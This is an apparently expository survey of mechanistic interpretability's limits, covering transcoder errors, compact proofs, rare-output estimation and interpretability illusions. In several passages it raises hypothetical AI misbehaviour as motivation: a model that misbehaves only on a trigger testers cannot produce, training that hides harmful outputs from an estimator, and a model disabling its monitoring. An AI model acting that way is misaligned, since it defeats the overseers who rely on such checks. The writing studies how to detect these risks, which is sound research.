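Most work on finding circuits still uses small models. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, report that most of it concerns models of about eight billion weights or fewer, and name a study of the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla as an exception. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, from May 2026, applies sparse features to the same task and model, GPT-2 small, that Wang and colleagues used in 2022. It uses this task partly because earlier work on the circuit is available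 for comparison. That makes the task a sensible place to test a method, but it also means that the best-understood behaviours belong to models far weaker than those people worry about.

The tests show how a particular model responds to particular interventions on the inputs that researchers tried. They give better evidence about causes than output scores can, and in the adding network, where researchers could try every input, the result is nearly a law. For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda say that activation patching supports no claim about behaviour outside the prompts used. A faithfulness of 0.9 on sentences about shops and drinks is an average over those sentences. A validated law also needs an estimate of the error on other kinds of sentence and a boundary beyond which the circuit stops being the explanation, and the score provides neither.

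## What an incomplete explanation leaves unpredicted

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between Mary and John left 13 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance unexplained. Their study also did not explain whatever the model computes in some of its layers. With larger models and more varied text, the gaps in an explanation have further sources, and researchers have measured several of them.

### Where the remainder comes from

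The difference between a list of activations $h$ and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$ is activity that no feature in the dictionary describes. Transcoders leave the same kind of error. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured this error for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the more capable Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million features and a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent. Their dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 per cent.

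These errors compound from layer to layer. When the team replaced the research model's original layers with transcoders, without correcting their errors, its most probable next token matched the original model's only 50 per cent of the time. The test was harder than one on ordinary text because it excluded every token that the original model predicted with high confidence.

In an attribution graph, each correction for these errors appears as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so nobody can trace where its influence came from. In one representative graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output led back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39 per cent began at error nodes. Cutting a graph down to a readable size leaves more unexplained. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other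 than errors. For a prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

The graphs also take the model's attention pattern as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows Haiku taking the letter B from the correct option, but not how Haiku identified that option as correct.

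The graphs can also miss causes because, by default, they show only active features. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku makes up an answer, part of the cause may be that a "can't answer" feature failed to activate.

The Anthropic researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from these successes. In one failure that matters especially for safety, they couldn't trace what made Haiku refuse a request for password-stealing software. They had disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the prompt was unlike the text on which they had trained the transcoder.

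### Rare harm fits inside a small remainder

Suppose a model gives a billion responses and an explanation correctly accounts for 99.9 per cent of them. That leaves a million unexplained. If the model does something seriously harmful once in every million responses, it does so 1,000 times. All 1,000 cases could be among the unexplained responses, and they would make up only a thousandth of them.

If harmful responses fell into the remainder by chance, it would contain about one of the 1,000. Coverage would be 99.9 per cent whether the remainder contained one harmful response or all 1,000. Coverage would have to exceed 99.9999 per cent before the remainder became too small to hold all of them.

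There is some reason to expect them to cluster there. Training a dictionary reduces its average error, so it does best on common kinds of text and may do badly on strange ones. The scrambled request is consistent with this, but it is only one example.

Checking the explanation against a random sample wouldn't help much. A sample of 10,000 responses has about a 1 per cent chance of including a harmful case, and a 95 per cent chance takes about three million responses. A large developer could run that many, and for a behaviour this frequent, plain testing might well be more useful than the explanation. But this assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an input can be very rare in training and common afterwards, especially if somebody chooses it on purpose. A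 user who finds a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, for example, can send it repeatedly.

### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

One way to limit the effect of a model's unexplained parts is to assume the worst about them. Ordinary ablation sets these parts to their averages. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the parts do whatever would hurt performance most. If the model would still give the right answer under that assumption, its answer for that input is proved correct, and one proof can often cover a large group of inputs.

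They tried this on one-layer transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 such models from different random starts, and the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. All of them used a simple mechanism, attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attended to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given one 50 and three 49s, the 50 therefore gets about 53 per cent of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s together.

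The most direct proof ignores the mechanism and runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that mix them, so nobody has to check the varied ones. Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, for example by treating all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assuming the worst about the whole group. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic needed to carry it out:

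| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing something about the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Relying on the mechanism for everything lowered the guarantee far more, because the mechanism only approximates what the models do. It leaves out small irregular contributions, and the proof has to assume that these combine in the most damaging way. When the team used a simple approximation for one minor path through the model, the guaranteed accuracy was 63 per cent with a careful limit on the approximation's error and practically zero with a cruder limit, although the models were as accurate as before.

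If a hundred components each add an unexplained error of plus or minus 1, and the errors are independent, their sum will usually lie within 20 of zero. But someone who can't prove that the errors are independent has to allow for a sum as far as 100 from zero. In the transformers, four grids of weights multiply together to decide where the model attends. A simple approximation of their product has a small error, but when the researchers approximated each grid separately and assumed the worst combination, the limit they got was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would be worse in deeper models than in these, which have only one layer.

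Better explanations did lead to better proofs. In models where a single pattern came closer to fully describing attention, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means, and cites two later papers in the same line of work.

Even the 95.31 per cent guarantee, though, is weak protection against rare harm. It allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, while the average model makes about 13,000. The method could in principle put an upper bound on the frequency of a particular harm instead of all errors. Somebody would have to define that harm formally and specify the distribution of inputs. To exclude a one-in-a-million event, the proof would also need to be tight to the sixth decimal place.

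### Estimating probabilities that sampling cannot reach

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. Their hundred-component problem becomes manageable if one presumes that errors are independent until there is evidence otherwise, but the result is then an estimate, not a proof. The Alignment Research Center, which wants to use explanations of networks to detect dangerous behaviour, has been developing such estimates for outputs too rare to observe.

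Wu and Hilton, who work there, tried to estimate how often a language model would give one particular token as its top prediction. They used models with one, two and four layers, and fed them strings of randomly drawn tokens, such as English words or fragments of computer code. To get the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings. They then selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, simple sampling would almost never produce the selected token.

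Importance sampling was the most accurate approach. It draws inputs from a different distribution, one that produces the rare output more often, and corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $q(x)$ its probability under the new distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output, $t$ is the token of interest, and the last bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. An input that the new distribution makes 10,000 times more likely counts for one ten-thousandth.

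The main alternative splits the model's final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The method estimates the token's probability as the share of these that would produce the token. It performed better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling.

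Wu and Hilton are still more interested in methods that use activations than in importance sampling, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. No feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen number, but anyone who sees that the function behaves like a random one can estimate the probability of getting that number at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only in response to a cue that testers can't produce would present a similar problem. Wu and Hilton suggest describing a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every situation the model might meet some tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under it. They note that catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one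 by accident.

These estimates also have errors. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results to fit the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice, and they propose a score that doesn't need the adjustment. They also find that recombining activations tends to overestimate the rarest events, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

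Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, copies them with slight variations, and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method samples from a fitted approximation to the model's activations, so the fit limits the accuracy of the estimate. The models are also still very small.

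*Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research in 2025 around a plainer test, outperforming random sampling. The group conjectures that some procedure that reasons from a network's structure, given suitable hints, can always estimate an average at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. This is a sensible standard for laws of AI behaviour too, because an explanation that predicts less accurately than running the model adds little wherever running it is possible.

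The group has met the standard for untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies networks of plain layers with random weights. The algorithm begins with a bell curve describing the inputs. At each layer it approximates the mean and spread of the activations, along with their most important departures from a bell curve, and so estimates the average output without running any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did better still on rare outputs, sometimes estimating probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30 per cent, with about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples need. The arithmetic often took longer in practice, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise the program.

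The method breaks down on trained networks, which are the ones worth explaining, because it relies on activations staying close to a bell curve, and training can make very specific departures from that curve important. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how quickly the difficulty grows. Some of the networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 directly from the weights, very close to the measured rate. With 32 weights, they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but with 432 weights they failed.

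The researchers did learn a lot about the 432-weight network. Five of its 16 internal units approximately track the largest number seen so far, in some cases with one position left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. The researchers extended the idea and built a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in their design or account for the errors in their approximations, so they couldn't derive the trained network's accuracy of 95.3 per cent. The group says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. GPT-2 small has about 270,000 times as many weights, so it seems fair that the group's executive director calls the programme an "ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

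### How much ignorance a prediction can tolerate

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to make good predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. That definition doesn't require knowing every part. Weapons codes also leave out some physics, and the laboratories accept the resulting uncertainty when it is small compared with the margin to failure.

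The same reasoning can apply to a network's choice of a single token. Suppose an explanation predicts that the logit for refusing a request will be 4 higher than the logit for complying, and someone has proved that the unexplained remainder can change this difference by at most 1. The choice flips at zero, so the margin is 4 − 1 = 3, and the model will refuse regardless of the remainder's effect.

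The "at most 1" is hard to prove. Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. If the error could never exceed 0.46, that would leave a comfortable margin of 3.10. But 0.46 is a difference between averages, and the error on a particular sentence could be much larger. Their search for bad cases found a gap as large as 3.09, which would leave a margin of only 0.47. Such gaps came from damaged networks, so they don't measure the error in normal use, but they show how far the worst cases can be from an average.

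Strict limits exist for some networks. According to Gross and colleagues, most formal verification of neural networks proves local robustness, meaning that the output stays the same for every sufficiently small change to a given input. Such a proof guarantees a margin only around an input someone already has, and nobody has the relevant inputs in the critical regime.

The problem gets worse with longer outputs. If an explanation has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting each token wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that it correctly predicts 1,000 tokens in a row is only about 37 per cent. Many of the errors will be harmless differences of wording, but others may involve tokens that change what the model does next, and a margin measured in logits doesn't show which. In JASON's petrol engine example, an engineer can measure the weakest spark that still lights the fuel. There is no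 established measure with a known threshold at which a model would disable its monitoring.

Engineers who can't reduce an uncertainty can sometimes increase the safety margin. Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could do something similar by training a model to lower a structural estimate of the probability of a harmful output, even if nobody had found an input that produces that output. The Alignment Research Center has tried using such estimates on a small scale to train one simple network to imitate another. The method worked, but no better than ordinary training. It also creates a new danger, because training can lower the estimate either by making harmful outputs rarer or by producing a model whose harmful outputs the estimate misses. Developers would need an independent way to tell which had happened.

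## Explanations that pass their tests and are wrong

An explanation can pass every test researchers tried and still be wrong about the part of the model it covers. Such an explanation is called an interpretability illusion. It is more dangerous than a known gap in an explanation, because people can allow for what they know is missing.

### A neuron with three meanings

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 asked what a song meant. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, the top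 ones described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only the Quora questions would have had good reason to label the neuron "song titles".

Many other neurons behaved in the same way. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators found a shared pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the random sets. They also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in activation space, so the result for neurons may not show that the neurons themselves mean something.

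Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are often neighbours with something in common. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the same direction picks out a different group of neighbours in each. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

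Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers checked whether a given word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most relations that looked solid in one collection did not hold in all four.

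### Stand-ins that stop matching the model

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) compared such simplified versions with the originals to see where they diverged.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The second layer does this by comparing lists of numbers that represent positions in the string. The researchers simplified the model by keeping only the few directions along which these lists varied most across 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the simplified model made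 almost exactly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

The compression seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar strings. These distinctions accounted for little of the variation in the training strings, so those strings gave no evidence that the distinctions mattered.

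Another simplification, which used no data, made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading attention over several. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns and differed from it only on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original got about 75 per cent of its predictions right and the simplified model did slightly better. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have overestimated the original, which is a more serious error for safety than underestimating it.

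Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement fell most when they simplified a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the text. On repeated words, it fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in other programming languages. Agreement did not noticeably fall on Java code with deeper nesting, however, so a simplified model can still match the original under some changes of input. The models were small, and the researchers expect that simplifying a whole circuit instead of a single head might make the divergence worse.

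### Patching a direction the network does not use

Activation patching can mislead too, although it should be a safer guide because it tests causes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can have exactly the expected effect without changing the part of the network that normally produces the behaviour.

Their example is a network with one input, $x$, and three hidden units, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose activations are $(x, 0, x)$. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$. Unit $a$ equals the input but has no effect on the output. Unit $b$ could affect the output but is always zero. Unit $c$ passes the input to the output.

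A researcher now patches along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which does not involve $c$ at all. This kind of patch replaces only the part of the activations $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose the source run has $x = 3$, with activations $(3,0,3)$, and the run under study has $x = 1$, with activations $(1,0,1)$. The projections on $v$ are $3/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. They differ by $\sqrt2$, and $\sqrt2\,v = (1,1,0)$, so the patched activations are $(2,1,1)$. The output is $2\cdot1 + 1\cdot1 = 3$, as if the input had been 3, but unit $c$ stays at 1. The difference in projection came from $a$, and $b$ passed it to the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input along $v$.

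Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between Mary and John. The model has to keep track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used an automatic search to find a direction that would reverse this information when patched. They searched both the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and a layer between the attention layers to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role in the circuit. Illusions are likely in layers of this second type because they expand their input to 3,072 activations and then compress the result to 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the expanded dimensions have no effect on anything later.

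The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's average logit lead over the wrong name, and how often it gave the wrong name the higher logit. A reduction of 100 per cent would bring the average lead to zero.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The whole middle layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
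| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole middle layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. If the layer normally carried the position of the names, this should have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Replacing a single direction within the layer did push it that way, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check easily.

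### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of the search method, reproduced the main contrast in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), but they object to the interpretation. In their experiments, patches flipped the answer about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the middle layer.

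Their main argument is that unit $c$, which everyone agrees is genuine, would also fail the check. The direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into two parts, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. The first has no effect on the output because $2(-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. If the researcher keeps only the second and patches from $x=3$ into $x=1$, the output is 1.4 instead of 3, so 80 per cent of the effect is lost.

The result depends on whether the remaining part is stretched to unit length before patching, as it is in Makelov and colleagues' code. Wu, Geiger and colleagues expect the stretching to make the loss larger, but with it the genuine unit gives an output of 3, so there is no loss. The illusory direction also gives 3, because the toy network has a single output. Only one direction, $(0,2,1)$, can influence that output, and every direction with any effect reduces to it. Without the stretching, both fail the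 check, and the genuine unit loses more of its effect (80 per cent) than the illusory direction does (60 per cent). The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the roles in it are artificial, since rotating the hidden units would make $v$ the genuine direction. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

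Wu, Geiger and colleagues also regard a flip rate of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. They note that a model whose probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half its logit difference without changing its behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 small does not start so close to even. Its average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so losing nearly half of that difference is a substantial change. Their criticism of a further experiment, on factual knowledge, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated a direction on the same single pair of facts, so the search only had to find some way of producing the other prompt's answer.

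The warning in Makelov and colleagues' paper still holds after this exchange, although the check is less reliable than they supposed. A patch that changes the output as predicted shows that the network can respond to that direction, but not that it ordinarily does. No input to the toy network produces the activations $(2,1,1)$, so the patch tests a state that the network never enters by itself. The result for the whole middle layer also counts against the view that the layer carries the names' position, and it doesn't depend on splitting a direction into parts.

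Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think that the two sides mostly have different goals, since a direction that lets people predict and control a model's response is useful whatever its normal role. That may be enough for steering, but a validated law has to predict what the model does when nobody is patching it, so the direction's normal role matters. If unit $a$ stopped following the input in some new situation while $c$ continued to, someone reading the network along $v$ would predict the wrong output.

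### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues asked how many different explanations could pass the usual tests at once. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either holds.

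The network was small enough to test every circuit. Of these, 85 gave the right answer on their own, with everything else deleted. Interpreting each unit in these circuits as a logical operation consistent with its activations gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. Starting instead with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for parts that matched their internal steps gave 159 different matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

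When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the tests.

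These counts overstate the difficulty for laws of behaviour, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and a law needs only the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. The exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs without noise, and all the surviving explanations agree on them. In a language model, though, explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the rest, and the perfect scores in this experiment show that present tests can fail to identify the right one.

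Something similar happened in research on how networks learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing any two of these rearrangements in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output the one that results from combining them. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Their explanation generalised the rotating dials that Nanda and colleagues had found in the network that adds.

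Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied the same set-up and disagreed that the network multiplies matrices. They argued that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the third place, and works out the answer from which cosets the permutations belong to. Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted this account equally well. When they looked for the multiplication itself, they found it only in a trivial case, where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

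In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared the accounts by turning them into proofs of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that find the largest number. They also found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The network's weights contain small sets of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrices from the first account shuffle the vectors within each set. As a result, the network's score for a candidate answer $z$ to the question $x$ followed by $y$ depends almost entirely on the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$. This combination leaves every object in place if and only if $z$ is correct.

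To prove accuracy, they build an idealised network from the explanation, calculate the margin by which its right answer beats the others, and then calculate the most the real network could differ from the ideal one. With the new explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for only 45 per cent of the networks they trained on five objects, in a third of the time needed to try every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from either of the older explanations alone, though a cleverer proof might exist. Still, two careful teams had explained the same small network differently, each with supporting experiments, and both had missed part of its structure.

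### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

One way to check a method is to apply it to a network with nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained them on copies of the models in which they had replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread.

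They then graded the resulting features with a common automatic procedure. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes a description of it. It then receives examples with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and randomised networks received similar scores, though in the smallest models the trained networks scored noticeably higher. The procedure can give low scores, as it did on a control in which a word received new random numbers every time it occurred, where scores were near chance.

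Even in a randomised network, the same word produces similar activations each time. A dictionary feature can therefore respond to the word "Tuesday" and be accurately labelled "Tuesday", although the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few. The standard scores barely reflected this difference.

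This weakens the case for a feature supported only by a good description. It does not weaken the experiments on Mary and John in the same way, because those depend on ablating parts of a model that can do the task, which a randomised model cannot do.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, January 2026) reported failures of two older methods. One treats attention as a map of relations between words, so if "Labradoodle" attends to "dog", that is taken as proof that the model represents a Labradoodle as a kind of dog. But by the middle layers, the activations at a word's position mixed information from several positions and no longer closely resembled the original word. The maps also still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the words' representations or added noise.

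The other method trains a simple predictor to recover properties that people list for a concept, such as what a dog looks like, from the numbers BERT uses to represent the word. On one standard list, the predictor scored 0.25 where the highest achievable score was 0.27. Shuffled properties scored only 0.10, although Abdelhalim and colleagues write that they did nearly as well as the real ones. A more telling test replaced each concept's true category with a random one, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal, and the score only fell to 0.23. This may be partly because all the other properties were still correct, but it means a high score is weak evidence that the model represents categories. Neither method recovers circuits, so these failures count against a way of reasoning that interpretability researchers sometimes share more than against circuit analysis itself.

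### Safeguards

A random baseline has to match the claim being tested. The comparison is a random direction for the meaning of a neuron, a network with random weights for a learned feature, and a set of shuffled properties for a predictor of properties. Heap and colleagues recommend making such comparisons routine, and the comparisons require few resources relative to the original work. They catch explanations that would have appeared whatever the model had learned. They would not have caught the four-direction version of the bracket model, which captured real structure and was misleading only on new patterns.

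To test whether an explanation applies more widely, researchers need to hold back whole kinds of input. If they build an explanation from Quora questions and check it on other Quora questions, they learn little about whether it holds for novels. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, where researchers used to study the retina with simple bars and grids. More tests with bars would not have shown that some retinal cells respond when an object moves differently from its background, which researchers discovered only by using more natural images. But a held-out set can include only situations that somebody has thought of and can safely produce, so passing it means the explanation has been tested in more situations but leaves the critical ones untested.

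Experiments are most informative when rival explanations predict different results. Stander and colleagues searched for matrix multiplication because one account required it and the other didn't. The sentences in which Wang and colleagues repeated both names can likewise test their account against a rival, that GPT-2 small simply avoids the name it has just read. That rule would still give "Mary" in those sentences, so the rise in errors counts against it. However, Wang and colleagues' own account doesn't explain why the model was still right most of the time.

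A test can distinguish an explanation from a rival only if someone has thought of the rival and the two make different predictions about a situation that is safe to try. Suppose two explanations agree on every available input but differ about an emergency. One predicts that the logit for refusing a dangerous instruction will be 4 above the logit for complying, and the other predicts that it will be 1 below. Since nobody can run the experiment that would decide between them, the difference of 5 between the predictions belongs in the uncertainty $U$, and it is larger than the margin of 4 that the more reassuring explanation predicted.

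## Predicting responses to new kinds of input

Researchers can use harmless inputs to practise predicting what a model would do in an emergency. They build an explanation from one kind of input, use it to predict what the model will do with another kind, and then run the model to check.

### Checking whether the usual algorithm still runs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, would answer correctly on five tasks. The tasks were to say who receives a gift (as in Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John), judge whether a price lay between two limits, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction not to answer questions about the Harry Potter books.

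The researchers then changed details that should not affect the answer, for example replacing American first names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, and dollars with liras. They looked for changes that made the model less accurate, and the ten they used lowered its accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Llama may have been trained on similar text, so these inputs are out-of-distribution only in the sense that they differ from the inputs used to develop the explanation.

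Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research proposed for the task. In the gift task, the algorithm determines whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence, then copies the name from that position. An automatic search finds the activations that encode this position, using 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that Llama answered correctly.

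Suppose that in a new sentence the poets Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu are working at a school, and Ouyang Xiu gives away a computer. The answer is Li Qingzhao, the first name. The researchers run Llama on this sentence, save the activations that should hold "first", and insert them into a run on a familiar sentence, in which William and Elizabeth are at the school and William gives away the computer. Llama would normally answer "Elizabeth", but if the inserted activations do hold "first", it should answer "William".

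The researchers repeat this with many familiar sentences. The new input's score, called the interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these runs in which Llama gives the answer that the algorithm implies. A low score suggests that the usual algorithm has broken down on the new input, so the researchers predict that Llama will answer incorrectly.

They graded the predictions by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

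Huang and colleagues compared their method with several that do not use the algorithm. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the tokens of its own answer. Another uses a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell the activations behind right answers from those behind wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the best score among these methods in each setting.

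| Change to the input | Counterfactual simulation | Best method that ignores the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in liras | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Typing errors in the price question | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| Chinese names in the gift sentence | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Gift question reworded | 0.815 | 0.749 |
| Labels in the city record translated | 0.939 | 0.908 |
| Example cities all from one country | 0.931 | 0.858 |
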